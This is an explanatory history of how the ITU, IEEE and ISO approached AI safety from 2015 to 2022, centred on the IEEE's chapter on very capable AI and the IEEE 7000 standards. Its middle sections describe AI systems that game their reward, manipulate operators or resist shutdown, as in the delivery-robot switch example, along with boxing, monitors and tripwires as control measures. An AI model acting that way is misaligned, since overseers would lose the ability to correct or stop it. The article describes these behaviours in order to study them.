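# How the ITU, the IEEE and ISO first took up AI safety, 2015 to 2022

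## What is a standards body, and how does a standard gain force?

A standards body is an organisation that publishes technical documents, mainly standards, agreed by committees of experts or national delegations. A standard sets out requirements or guidance, and following it is voluntary unless a law, a contract or a buyer demands it. Standards cover things such as the dimensions of shipping containers, the radio link between a laptop and a router, and how a factory manages quality.

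Between about 2015 and 2022, several of these bodies began to work on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI): the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) with its partner, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their committees' membership and votes limited what they could write, and whether anyone followed it depended mostly on forces outside the bodies.

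### Who sits at the table

The ITU, founded in 1865, is the oldest of the three bodies and has been a United Nations agency since 1949. Its members are governments, but companies and universities can also join, which is unusual for the UN. In 2018 it had 193 member states and over 700 private entities, including Google and Facebook. Study groups of states and companies write its standards, which are called "Recommendations".

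ISO and the IEC are federations of national bodies, such as the British Standards Institution (BSI) and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). The IEC handles electrical and electronic technology and ISO nearly everything else. Each country has one vote. Companies have no seat, so their engineers work through a national committee that settles the country's position. In 1987 the two organisations pooled their work on information technology in a joint committee, which had published some 3,000 standards by 2019, according to *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019), a report for an Oxford research centre. The joint committee's AI subcommittee is known as SC 42.

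The IEEE is a professional society of engineers in which states have no special role. Its standards arm, the IEEE Standards Association, runs projects under two methods, described in its *IEEE Standards Development Process* (2022). Under the individual method, experts represent only themselves and have one vote each. Under the entity method, the voters are companies, universities and government bodies, also with one vote each.

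These differences mattered for AI risk because many of the people with something to contribute were outsiders to standards work. A philosopher could attend an IEEE meeting, since the rules keep meetings open to all interested parties, but would normally need a nomination from a national body to join an ISO working group. Standards bodies also charge fees, and most of the people with the right expertise already work in industry, as the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out in *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023). Drafts are usually not public, and a finished standard can cost hundreds of pounds to read.

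### From proposal to periodic review

Suppose the British national body wants an ISO standard on the brakes of delivery robots. It fills in a form, nominates a project leader and attaches a draft or an outline. The countries that participate in the relevant committee then have about three months to vote. ISO used to accept a proposal on a simple majority of them. Under the rules of ISO/IEC (2026), the proposal needs two-thirds of those voting and, except in smaller committees, at least five of the countries in favour must also nominate experts to work on it.

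The experts form a working group, where they serve as individuals and do not formally represent the countries that nominated them. The group takes no votes, according to the handbook that ISO was giving its delegates in early 2016. It passes working drafts around until the members are satisfied. The parent committee then usually circulates the result to its member countries, which have eight to sixteen weeks to comment under the current rules. The committee must respond to every comment.

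In the next and most important ballot, every national body in ISO has about three months to vote, whether or not it helped with the draft. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating countries' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. ISO doesn't count abstentions or "no" votes without technical reasons. Suppose 30 participating countries and 10 others vote. If the participating countries vote 20 to 10 in favour, the draft meets the two-thirds test, and the ten "no" votes are exactly a quarter of the 40 cast. One "no" from the other ten countries would then defeat the draft. A draft that passes can go straight to publication if it has no technical changes; otherwise it may need one more yes-or-no ballot.

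The committee has to review the standard within five years of first publication and confirm, revise or withdraw it. A committee that only wants to survey a field can instead publish a technical report, which requires a simple majority and cannot contain requirements or recommendations.

The IEEE follows the same broad process with different safeguards. After the working group finishes its draft, a separate balloting group votes on it. Under IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual*, no single interest category, such as producers or users, may make up more than a third of that group, and 75% of its members should respond to the first ballot. Approval requires 75% of the votes. Even when a draft has enough votes, the group must consider every negative vote that came with a comment, as IEEE (2023) stresses in its principles.

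All of these bodies say they work by consensus, which their rules define more narrowly than ordinary speech does. ISO/IEC define it as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on matters of substance from any important group with a stake in the outcome, reached through a process that tries to take account of all views. It need not be unanimous, and the committee's leaders judge whether it exists. A single delegate who keeps objecting has a right to a hearing and can appeal, but cannot veto a standard. A large company or a bloc of countries has more power, because the leaders may well count it as an important interest, and the easiest way to meet its objection is to soften the text. Cihon saw this as a strength, since small changes often bring the experts together. It works less well when people disagree about whether a risk is real, because small changes of wording can't settle that.

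The process is slow compared with software development. In 2016 ISO offered its committees tracks of 24, 36 or 48 months from start to publication, with 36 as the default. At the IEEE, drafting takes from six months to more than three years, and balloting from six months to more than a year. An IEEE project has four years before it needs an extension, and the finished standard then stays active for ten years. The ITU can be much quicker with technical texts that nobody contests. In 2001 it introduced a fast-track procedure under which a text could pass as little as four weeks after the last call for comments, as Light Reading's *ITU Speeds Standards Process* reported at the time.

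These are long periods for AI. A default-track ISO project that began in June 2016 would have ended in June 2019. In June 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. By June 2019, OpenAI had built GPT-2 and was withholding the full version for fear of misuse. A committee can cope with this pace by writing guidance on how an organisation should manage its risks, which dates slowly, rather than on how a particular kind of system should behave.

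### How a voluntary document comes to bind

None of these bodies can compel anyone to use its standards, and ISO does not check who does. Outside auditing firms issue certifications, which are findings that an organisation or product meets a standard. Many companies nevertheless follow standards at real expense.

The simplest reason to follow a standard is that products have to work together. A laptop built without IEEE 802.11, the standard behind Wi-Fi, could not join its buyer's Wi-Fi network. The ITU's Recommendations spread the same way. They are non-binding, but the ITU says operators generally comply because the Recommendations are high quality and let networks connect across the world. Cihon describes this as a coordination game, in which everyone gains by doing what the others do, so nobody needs to enforce the standard once it exists.

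Cihon models safety and pollution differently, as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two firms share a river, and a filter costs its owner 3 and is worth 2 to each firm. If both fit one, each gains 4, pays 3 and comes out 1 ahead. But a firm that leaves the filter to its neighbour comes out 2 ahead, and a firm that fits one alone loses 1. Each firm does better without a filter whatever its neighbour does, so neither fits one and both gain nothing. A written standard for filters does not change these payoffs. Someone outside has to make compliance worth the money, and there are three common ways to do this.

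Governments can cite a standard in law. The US workplace-safety regulator often does this with ANSI standards. Its rule on hard hats requires employers to supply helmets that meet ANSI's specification, which makes a private body's document legally binding. The European Union prefers to let companies choose how to show compliance. A company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the European Commission has cited under an EU law, is presumed to comply with that law, but it may prove compliance some other way. The EU later took this approach in its AI Act. Courts can add pressure even where no statute mentions a standard, because a judge may treat it as a measure of reasonable care.

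A standard can gain force through public procurement. In 2014 the European standards bodies published EN 301 549, written specifically for public buyers, on making computers, phones and software usable by disabled people. A ministry can copy its requirements into a tender for new software. No supplier has to comply, but one that doesn't won't win the contract.

Private customers can do the same by demanding certification. ISO 14001 is a management system standard, which covers how an organisation runs a process, in this case managing its environmental impact, but not how its products must perform. In 1999 Ford and General Motors told their suppliers to get certified to it. By 2017 there were over 360,000 certificates in 171 countries, according to Cihon, although the whole process could cost more than $100,000 for a single site. He takes this as evidence that firms will bear real costs for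 a voluntary standard, which seems right. He also grants that ISO 14001 has not solved the larger environmental problems. A company can be certified for having a system to manage its emissions and still have high emissions.

Each of these three levers works only where there is a sale, a site or a contract. Cihon's main warning about AI was therefore that the further an activity is from ordinary market transactions, the harder it is to get anyone to adopt a standard for it. Nobody buys an experiment inside a research laboratory, so he thought an enforced standard for safety in basic AI research was unlikely unless the AI community made a concerted effort to get one.

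### What "AI safety" meant around 2015

In those years, people could mean quite different things by "AI safety", and they often misunderstood each other. The delivery robot from earlier, now working in a hospital, can serve as an example.

An engineer on a standards committee would have thought first of functional safety, the discipline of making equipment such as brakes behave safely when its parts or controls fail. The engineer lists the hazards, estimates how likely and how severe each one is, and adds protection until the remaining risk is tolerable. For a safety function in continuous use, the lowest grade in the parent standard, IEC 61508, allows a dangerous failure rate of between one in a million and one in 100,000 per hour of operation, and the strictest allows between one in a billion and one in 100 million. Versions of the method govern car electronics and the control software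 of nuclear reactors. The method depends on somebody being able to write down the safe behaviour in advance, which is easy enough for a brake but much harder for a system that has learned its behaviour from data.

A lawyer or ethicist would have asked how the robot treats people. Perhaps it films patients without their knowledge, or its speech recognition fails to understand some patients' accents, so they wait longer for their medicine. Nothing has broken in either case, and the robot may be working as its designers planned. The concerns are privacy, discrimination, transparency and who is responsible for the harm.

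The worry that made headlines was about machines far more capable than this one. A hospital might hand its deliveries to an AI system that can outplan its staff. If the goal the system has learned only roughly matches what the staff want, it may pursue that goal in ways they did not foresee. It also has a reason to stop them from switching it off, because it can't make deliveries while it is off. Researchers called the missing property "corrigibility", which means that a system lets its operators correct it or shut it down without resisting, something that neither better brakes nor a privacy policy provides.

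This last concern was decades old, but it reached a wide public only in 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. He argued, roughly, that a machine's intelligence does little to constrain its goals, and that almost any goal is easier to achieve for a machine that keeps running, keeps its goal and acquires resources. A machine much more capable than people could therefore end up with a goal nobody would have chosen and that nobody could correct, so he concluded that its makers have to work out how to control it before they build it. Critics doubted that such machines would be built soon, or that intelligence would come with such single-minded goals.

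In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many leading AI researchers signed it, which made the subject more respectable. The letter was mild, and the research agenda attached to it ranged from self-driving cars and privacy law to the control of superintelligent machines, so someone concerned about any one of these could sign.

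In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, most of them at Google or OpenAI, published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They asked what could go wrong with an ordinary learning system such as an office cleaning robot. It might knock over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter, or earn its reward by hiding the mess instead of removing it. It might try a wet mop on an electrical socket, fail badly when moved from an office to a factory floor, or need more human checking than anyone has time to give. Researchers could test these problems in a laboratory that year, and the problems linked the engineer's idea of an accident to Bostrom's idea of a goal gone wrong. The paper probably came closer than anything else published in the period to material that a technical committee could have used.

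The committees had already written about robots. ISO 13482, published in 2014, sets safety requirements for personal care robots, which fetch things around the home, help a person move, or carry a passenger. It mostly covers functional safety, such as hazards from batteries, sharp edges and collisions, but it also requires makers to deal with the hazard of wrong decisions by the robot itself.

BSI went further in April 2016 with BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots. It applies the familiar method of hazard analysis to ethical harm. The designer looks for ways a robot could deceive people, invade their privacy or make them dependent on it, and then reduces the risk as they would for a physical injury such as a trapped finger. The guide mentions learning systems that exceed their remit, but only as one hazard on a long list. It was a national document that gave guidance and set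 no requirements.

The British roboticist Alan Winfield observed in December 2016 that most earlier work on robot ethics had been national. The main exception was a 2006 roadmap from a European research network. In his blog post, named *Ethically Aligned Design* after the IEEE's new draft guidelines, Winfield (2016) was pleased that a body with international reach had taken up the subject. He noted that the IEEE had also developed the Wi-Fi standard.

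## What did the IEEE say in 2016 about the safety of very capable AI?

In December 2016 the IEEE published advice for people trying to build AI that matches or exceeds humans across most tasks. The advice fills seven pages of *Ethically Aligned Design*, the draft guidelines that Winfield had welcomed, and is more specific than one might expect from a standards body. For example, the IEEE advised teams to make sure their operators can switch the system off, and to decide beforehand which surprises will trigger a special review. Most of the six committee members who wrote those pages came from the small research community that had worried about superintelligence for years.

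### The Global Initiative

The committee belonged to the IEEE Global Initiative for Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems, a programme of the IEEE Standards Association. Informal work began in late 2015 and the public launch followed in April 2016, according to Adam Newman's slides *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*. Newman, a senior director at the association, said the founders launched it to get beyond both fear and uncritical admiration of the technology, and to show that attention to ethics would help innovation and make people less afraid.

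Konstantinos Karachalios, who ran the Standards Association and had a doctorate in nuclear reactor safety, gave the same reasons in IEEE Standards University's *Ethical Standards for AI/AS Development*. He added that engineers who build first and think about the harm later may take humanity "to places where nobody wants to go". An organisation that hoped to calm people could easily have left out superintelligence, the most frightening subject available.

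Raja Chatila, a roboticist in Paris, chaired the Initiative, and Kay Firth-Butterfield, a British barrister and part-time judge, was vice-chair. The executive director was John Havens, a writer who had worked in public relations and spent fifteen years as a professional actor. Winfield, who co-chaired the committee on general principles, doubted that the draft would have appeared so soon without Havens's energy. Most meetings took place by phone, but Winfield met his colleagues in person in The Hague at the end of August 2016, less than four months before publication. *Ethically Aligned Standards* (Havens, 2017) described the task as producing a practical guide for technologists and said that the result was not a professional code of ethics.

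The draft came out on 13 December 2016. More than a hundred people had contributed, mostly from North America and Europe, and IEEE invited public comments until the following March. Eight committees each wrote a chapter, on general principles, building human values into machines, research and design methods, very capable AI, personal data, autonomous weapons, economic and humanitarian questions, and law. Each chapter sets out "issues", with some background and "candidate recommendations". One issue in the chapter on methods is that developers use components whose workings they don't understand. The committee's recommendations included a recorder for the system's computations, similar to an aircraft's flight recorder.

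The word "candidate" mattered because the Initiative ran under Industry Connections, an IEEE programme for ideas that might later lead to standards, so the draft never went through the IEEE's formal ballot. *Ethically Aligned Design* states at the front, in capital letters, that it is not an IEEE standard. It also warns that committee members may not have reached final consensus on the content. Unusual ideas were much easier to publish this way, because anyone could apply to join, each committee looked after its own chapter, and no outside voters had to approve the result. This also meant that nobody outside the committee had committed to it.

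### The committee and its sources

Malo Bourgon and Richard Mallah chaired the committee on very capable AI. Bourgon was chief operating officer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that had spent more than a decade studying how to control superintelligent machines. Mallah was director of AI projects at the Future of Life Institute, which had published the open letter of January 2015, and headed advanced analytics at the software company Cambridge Semantics.

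The other members were Paul Christiano, a doctoral student at Berkeley who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"; Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell; Carrick Flynn, a research assistant at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford; and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. A few researchers from Oxford and Cambridge, including Anders Sandberg and Huw Price, also worked on the text at the meeting in The Hague.

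The committee cited 19 works in the chapter's endnotes, not counting Wikipedia entries and one organisation's website. Its members wrote or co-wrote six of them, and their colleagues at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute wrote another eight. The chapter's sense of the stakes and its closing moral norm came from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Its list of things that can go wrong came largely from "Concrete Problems", by Amodei and colleagues. The idea of corrigibility came from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and three others, and further problems to work on came from a 2016 research agenda by Jessica Taylor and colleagues at MIRI.

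The safety community's ideas reached the IEEE directly, because some of the people who had written about them joined its committee on very capable AI. Others from that community sat on at least four of the other seven committees. Mallah chaired the one on autonomous weapons, whose members included the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was on the one about human values.

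The chapter was well informed as a result, but it represented a narrow group. None of the six listed an affiliation with a company building the most advanced AI. If engineers from Google and Facebook had argued over every line, the text would probably have been blander, but their employers would have had some reason to regard it as their own.

### A safety mindset and five research goals

The chapter covers four issues, two of them technical. The committee began by claiming that unintended behaviour grows more dangerous as AI systems become more capable, that is, able to pursue more complex objectives, with more autonomy, in a wider range of settings.

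The IEEE committee was concerned with systems that maximise an objective function, a numerical score of how well they are doing. A slight mistake in designing the score is only a nuisance in a weak system but may cause great harm in a strong one. The committee took examples from Amodei and colleagues, who described a cleaning robot that might cheat to get its reward, experiment dangerously or fail in unfamiliar places. It also cited Bostrom's argument that such systems may try to preserve themselves and acquire resources, an earlier form of which the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had made in 2008. The committee noted that an objective could specifically discourage such behaviour.

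The committee therefore wanted teams to put significantly more effort into safety research as their systems improved, and to avoid these problems in advance. It also recommended a "safety mindset", adapting an idea from the security expert Bruce Schneier. One of Schneier's examples was a toy ant farm that comes with a card for ordering live ants by post. Someone with a security mindset notices that they could use the card to have ants sent to anybody they like. An AI team with a safety mindset would look for ways its system could go wrong while everyone else still expected it to work. The committee suggested studying adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to fool a model, often so slightly that a person would not notice.

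The committee then set five goals for every AI research team. The broadest was to contribute to research on known safety problems, such as those in "Concrete Problems" and the MIRI agenda. It also pointed to work by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley on robots that start out unsure what a person wants and learn it from the person's behavior.

Another goal was transparency. Teams should build and share inspection tools so that operators can understand how a system reasons. The committee also wanted each team to understand in theory why its system works, at least well enough to be sure that the system will avoid the failures above even if its abilities suddenly jump or it moves from a small test environment to the wider world. This is a demanding requirement because good behavior in a test is not enough to meet it. The team also needs a reason to believe that the system will go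 on behaving well elsewhere.

The committee also said that teams should build secure environments for testing systems that might be unsafe, including ways of "boxing" a system, or cutting it off from the outside world. And it said they should make systems that fail gracefully when they meet hostile inputs, unfamiliar data or some other large change. Functional safety engineers would have been familiar with the goal of graceful failure, but perhaps not with the idea that a system might unexpectedly and rapidly become more capable, which was one of the changes the committee listed.

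The remaining goal was corrigibility. The committee wrote that, ideally, a system would even help its operators shut it down or modify it. This is hard to achieve. Suppose the hospital's delivery robot scores 10 for finishing its round and 0 if someone switches it off. It then does better by keeping people away from the switch. If the designers make being switched off worth 12, the robot does best by pressing the switch itself or alarming a nurse into pressing it. If both outcomes are worth exactly 10, it has no reason to prevent or cause a shutdown, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working or to put one in any other machine it helps design.

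Soares and his colleagues had examined proposals of this kind in 2015 and concluded that none met all the requirements they had set. The committee also cited a more encouraging 2016 result by Stuart Armstrong and Laurent Orseau, who showed that some simple learning systems can be built so that repeated interruptions do not teach them to avoid being interrupted. But nobody yet knew how to provide what the committee was asking for in a highly capable system. It was a reasonable research goal, though a standard could hardly have required it, because an auditor would have had no way to check it.

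### Safety from the start

The second technical issue was that safety may be difficult to add later. The committee compared AI systems with brains, which natural selection produced by keeping whatever worked slightly better. It would be hard to take a brain apart and rebuild it so that people could trust it with unlimited power, and AI produced by a similar brute-force search might be just as hard to align with what its operators want. At the other extreme, the committee imagined systems that are perfectly rational and easy to understand. It expected real systems to fall in between, with people designing some parts and finding the rest by trial and error. It advised anyone setting out to build a highly capable system to choose a development method that would make the result easy to align, since changing methods late might be very hard.

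The committee drew an analogy with the programming language C, whose designers had to decide how a program should store a piece of text. One option is to store the length first, so "WARD 7" becomes the number 6 followed by six characters. C instead stores the six characters followed by a zero to mark the end, which saves memory and is elegant. But a program that copies text until it reaches the zero can write past the memory set aside for it. If it has set aside 8 bytes and someone types 20 characters, the program copies 21 bytes, including the zero, and the last 13 overwrite whatever was stored next. An attacker who chooses those bytes carefully can take control of the program. This is called a buffer overflow, and the committee said it was still one of the most common and damaging kinds of software vulnerability in 2016. It argued that the designers of C could perhaps have avoided the problem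 if they had considered security as well as memory and elegance.

The analogy works well as a warning about early choices, because so much software came to depend on the way C handles text that it could not easily be changed. It is less helpful about what to choose instead. Programmers already knew a safer option, which was to store the length of a text before the text itself, although even that only helps if the program checks the length against the space available. AI teams in 2016 had no equivalent option to look up for highly capable systems, so the committee could tell them to compare methods with safety in mind but not which method would come out best.

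The committee's rule of thumb was that a potentially dangerous system should be "safe by design", meaning that extra precautions should turn out to be unnecessary if everything goes to plan. It did not count a system that had strong incentives to manipulate its operators, and was prevented only by restrictions on its actions, as safe by design, since its safety would depend entirely on those restrictions working. The committee said teams should still use boxes, monitors, tripwires and limits on what a system can do, but only as a fail-safe.

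Engineers who design factory machines rank protections in much the same way. They prefer a press that closes too gently to crush a hand to a dangerous press with a guard around it. This recommendation probably fitted most easily into the habits of a standards body. But engineers can measure how hard a press closes, and in 2016 there was no accepted way to measure whether an AI system had an incentive to manipulate people.

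### Review boards and openness

The other two issues concerned the people doing the research. The committee expected them to face increasingly hard questions, including whether some AI systems might themselves deserve moral consideration. It also warned that researchers tend to be optimistic about their own work. To counter this, it recommended that any organisation trying to create very capable and autonomous AI set up a review board, like those that have long reviewed research on people in medicine and social science. It said the organisation's researchers should press for one.

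The board should consist of impartial experts from different fields and should follow a project from the beginning. The organisation should decide in advance which events will trigger a special review. The committee gave three examples: a system does dramatically better than expected, it rapidly improves itself, or it resists correction. Setting the triggers early is sensible because a team that has just had an exciting result is badly placed to judge whether it is alarming. The first trigger also requires the team to write down what it expects, since otherwise it could claim afterwards that it had expected the result.

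The committee named Google DeepMind and a smaller company, Lucid AI, as organisations that already had boards. It hoped that the industry would develop common standards for them, perhaps through the Partnership on AI, which several large technology companies had founded a few months earlier. It did not say who should appoint a board's members. Nor did it say whether a board could stop a project, so a board that could only give advice would meet all of the committee's recommendations.

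In the same part of the chapter, the committee asked for designs that would lead to good outcomes "regardless of the moral fortitude of the research team". Whoever controls a very powerful system faces great temptation, so the outcome should depend as little as possible on their virtue. This conflicts with corrigibility, because a system that accepts every correction from its operators will accept harmful ones from bad operators, and it would stop being corrigible if it overruled them. The committee did not discuss this serious conflict, though a review board might keep some check on the people in charge.

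The last issue was that future AI might change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolutions did. The committee wrote that this could bring unprecedented prosperity, but that a good outcome would take a concerted effort by the AI community. It noted that research was moving from universities into companies, which have commercial reasons for secrecy, and asked researchers to keep sharing safety work across companies and borders. It thought the case for openness was less clear for other research, and that researchers there should weigh the benefits of publication against the risks.

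The committee also recommended that researchers who believe their laboratory has fallen behind the best safety practice should be able to raise this with the wider research community "without fear of retribution". It did not mention that letting them complain outside their workplace would require changes to employment contracts and confidentiality agreements. The committee ended with Bostrom's "common good principle", under which superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity and in line with widely shared ethical ideals.

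### The second draft

The first draft drew over 200 pages of comments. By the time the IEEE released the second, in December 2017, the Initiative had grown from about 100 people to more than 250, with new members from China, Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil. The new draft had thirteen sections, up from eight, and over 120 issues and recommendations, up from over 80. The Initiative had also inspired the first eleven projects in the IEEE 7000 series of standards. In a background note issued with the draft, the IEEE described the Initiative's founding aim as moving beyond "the paranoia", where earlier accounts had mentioned only fear.

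The chapter on very capable AI stayed in the second draft, published in 2017, and grew from seven pages to ten. Its tone changed, most visibly in the summary. The 2016 summary began with a comparison to the agricultural and industrial revolutions and the promise of prosperity. The 2017 summary omits both, refers to "alleged" artificial general intelligence, and says that unintended behaviour will become more dangerous "according to some theories". It also compares AI with other powerful technologies and names misuse as a source of risk alongside poor design, whereas the first draft's chapter had dealt almost entirely with accidents.

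An editor may simply have liked the word "alleged", since the same summary also mentions the "alleged potential" of machines to act autonomously. In one respect the new text went further than the 2016 one, in which the committee wrote that some kinds of AI might be much easier to align than others. The 2017 summary says that some designs for general AI probably cannot be aligned with human interests at all, so developers should find out how different designs will behave as they become more capable.

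IEEE planned for members to vote on every candidate recommendation before it published a final version in 2019. The first edition, published that year, did not include the chapter on very capable AI.

### Objections to the chapter

The sharpest objection to the first draft came from Artificial General Intelligence Inc., a company with an obvious interest in the subject. It argued that such thinking increases fear and could slow technology that ought to advance quickly. It also complained that nobody had shown that general AI was close to existing, or would be in the foreseeable future.

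That forecast now looks poor, since general-purpose language models were in wide use within six years. But the objection would have been weak even if the forecast had been right. The committee gave no date for very capable AI, and addressed most of its advice to teams that intended to build it. If safety is hard to add later, that advice is useful only before the systems exist. The committee also did not ask for a ban, a licence or a pause. Its seven pages of voluntary suggestions, which begin by promising prosperity, would probably not have delayed anyone much. The company had a better point about fear in general, because a public that expects killer robots may well demand bad rules. The remedy is to describe the risk accurately, and the chapter's tone is sober.

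The IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback* reproduces the comments on the second draft as they arrived. There are about 70 submissions, 16 of them from groups of engineering students at the University of Virginia. Intel sent comments, and so did GoodAI, a Czech company working towards general AI. The list of contributors does not include Google, DeepMind, Facebook, Microsoft or OpenAI, the laboratories best placed to act on the chapter, though they may have read the draft.

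Fear came up again in those comments. Karen Rivoire, who had spent 27 years in marketing and human resources, wrote that work on sustainability had shown that fear-mongering does not succeed. She wanted an end to images of "men and robots taking over". Her complaint was about images, so the IEEE could have accepted it without dropping any of the chapter's recommendations.

Emil Vlad, a professional engineer, raised a more practical problem. He said a recommendation in the chapter on very capable AI was right in theory, but that companies often failed to follow such advice even with existing automated systems. He mostly blamed managers, who cut corners to save time and money under pressure from customers and competitors. He wanted the law to make companies bear the cost of the accidents they cause. This is the same problem as the two firms and the river filter, and Vlad had apparently seen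 it happen. The committee had no answer to it. It appealed to researchers' sense of responsibility, but even researchers who fully agree may have managers who press them to meet deadlines.

Vlad also made two technical points about other chapters that apply to this one. He doubted that people could ever fully understand very advanced AI, since they often use it precisely for problems that are too complex for them. The committee only wanted teams to understand a system well enough to rule out particular failures, though even this may not be possible. Vlad also pointed out that stopping is not always safe. An aircraft's flight management system, for example, has to keep working in some reduced form, because a complete failure can itself cause an accident. The committee had partly covered this by asking for systems that fail gracefully. But it wrote as though operators could always safely shut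 a system down, and a hospital or power grid that had come to rely on AI might not be able to.

Ross Nippoldt, a software tester at Thomson Reuters, objected to self-regulation. He listed industries that had failed at it, from banking to tobacco, and asked the IEEE to recommend independent checks by third parties. The first draft already included such a recommendation in a different chapter, where the committee on design methods called for an independent international body to check whether products meet ethical criteria. Its examples were software that helps cars to park and a companion robot that is supposed to watch children. The committee on very capable AI, which dealt with machines that might transform the world, had asked only for review boards that each organisation would set up for itself.

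## What became of the IEEE's guidelines?

The IEEE published the first edition of *Ethically Aligned Design* in March 2019. It has nearly 300 pages and eleven chapters, none of them about very capable AI. The Initiative also led to a series of formal standards, some of which were still unfinished in 2026. One finished standard, on fail-safe design, covers a small part of what the missing chapter on very capable AI had recommended.

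### The 2019 first edition

The first edition opens with Aristotle and names human flourishing as its ultimate goal. Under its eight general principles, the people who create AI systems should respect human rights, treat human well-being as a main measure of success, and let individuals control their data. They should provide evidence that a system works, let people find out the basis of each decision, and build the system to give "an unambiguous rationale for all decisions made". They should also guard against misuse and specify what operators need to know.

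Some of this was impossible in 2019. Nobody could give an unambiguous rationale for every output of a large neural network, so a company that took the accountability principle literally would have had to give up much of modern machine learning.

The summary lists the dangers people were discussing at the time, such as discrimination, lost privacy, lost skills and attacks on critical infrastructure. It does not mention systems that resist correction. Its closest recommendation is that governments and industry identify the decisions they should never delegate to machines, and adopt rules to keep those decisions under effective human control.

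The recommendations had a higher status than those in the drafts. The Initiative dropped the word "candidate" after a further review, and the Board of Governors of the IEEE Standards Association endorsed the book and offered it to businesses and governments as guidance. The book was still not a standard, and it carries a disclaimer at the front that its views are not necessarily those of the IEEE. The endorsement also did not cover chapters left out of the first edition.

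The Initiative could not include three chapters in *Ethically Aligned Design* "for timing reasons". They covered very capable AI, autonomous weapons and extended reality (which includes virtual reality). In the acknowledgements, the Initiative thanked the committees responsible and described their work as ongoing. Once the IEEE had reviewed and accepted the chapters, they could still be added to *Ethically Aligned Design* or appear in another IEEE publication.

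Near the end of the book, the Initiative explained that its reviewers had checked whether the chapters agreed with one another, how mature each one was, and whether it fitted the IEEE's existing policy statements. They also considered the IEEE's need to stay neutral, and therefore credible, in areas where it might become active later.

The Initiative did not connect these criteria to the missing chapters, so any other motive can only be inferred. The chapters may have been left out only because they were not ready in time. The committee on very capable AI was small and its members had other jobs, and the chapter on extended reality, hardly a controversial subject, was also late. But the chapter on very capable AI had already been through two drafts and two rounds of public comment, while the chapters on classical ethics and well-being were ready in time even though they were not in the first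 draft.

It was also harder to stay neutral on superintelligence and weapons than on most of the Initiative's other subjects. It seems plausible that reviewers moved more slowly on those two chapters, or wanted changes that the committees were reluctant to make. Nothing in the first edition suggests that the IEEE had rejected either chapter. That edition still listed Bourgon and Mallah as chairs of their committee, and Mallah also sat on the Initiative's executive committee.

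### Fourteen projects and nine standards

The first edition lists fourteen standards projects, numbered P7000 to P7013, and credits eight of them to particular committees of the Initiative. Four came from the committee on personal data and none from the committee on very capable AI, whose technical advice was mostly research goals. By mid-2026 the IEEE had published nine of the fourteen, three were still open, and two were no longer on its list of AI projects.

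Most of the finished standards deal with systems that companies already sell. The transparency standard sets levels that an assessor can measure and test, and IEEE (2022) applies it to robots and to software such as medical diagnosis programs. The bias standard, which IEEE (2025) summarises, covers how to choose the data for checking an algorithm and how to state the limits within which it works. A company that followed it would test a hospital robot's speech recognition on the accents of the hospital's patients and warn buyers about accents it had not tested.

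Others are narrower. IEEE (2021) covers how employers handle data about their staff. Another standard (IEEE, 2021) is a set of definitions in formal logic that robot designers and ethicists can use to avoid misunderstanding each other. IEEE (2024), which began as a project after the first edition came out, gives guidance on machines that imitate empathy. The unfinished projects include IEEE's *Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems*, about machines that steer people's behaviour or emotions, and its *Standard for Child and Student Data Governance*.

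The work took far longer than the organisers had expected. The form that authorised P7006, IEEE's *Standard for Personal Data Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agent* (2017), set a target of August 2018, seventeen months away, for sending a finished text to final approval. No standard in the series appeared before 2020. According to IEEE's dates, the privacy standard took more than five years (IEEE, 2022), the standard on fail-safe design took seven (IEEE, 2024), and a standard on machine-readable privacy terms took eight (IEEE, 2026). Horizon, a research institute at the University of Nottingham, reports in *IEEE P70003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias is published!* that the bias standard took seven years. Unpaid volunteers write the IEEE's standards, which probably explains some of the delay.

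In the table below, "by" marks the latest date by which a project existed, for cases where the first authorisation date is not available.

| Project | Subject | Authorised | Published, or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7000 | Ethical concerns in system design | By end of 2017 | 15 September 2021 |
| IEEE 7001 | Transparency | By end of 2017 | 4 March 2022 |
| IEEE 7002 | Data privacy | 7 December 2016 | 19 April 2022 |
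| IEEE 7003 | Algorithmic bias | By end of 2017 | 24 January 2025 |
| IEEE P7004 | Child and student data | By end of 2017 | Open in March 2026 |
| IEEE 7005 | Employers' data | 23 March 2017 | 19 November 2021 |
| IEEE P7006 | Personal AI agents | 23 March 2017 | Absent from January 2026 list |
| IEEE 7007 | Definitions for robot ethics | 18 May 2017 | 12 November 2021 |
| IEEE P7008 | Nudging | 15 June 2017 | Open in June 2026 |
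| IEEE 7009 | Fail-safe design | 15 June 2017 | 5 July 2024 |
| IEEE 7010 | Effects on well-being | By end of 2017 | 2020 |
| IEEE P7011 | Trustworthiness of news sources | By March 2019 | Open in July 2026 |
| IEEE 7012 | Machine-readable privacy terms | 6 December 2017 | 20 January 2026 |
| IEEE P7013 | Facial analysis | By March 2019 | Working group dissolved in December 2019; absent from January 2026 list |
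| IEEE 7014 | Emulated empathy | 13 June 2019 | 28 June 2024 |

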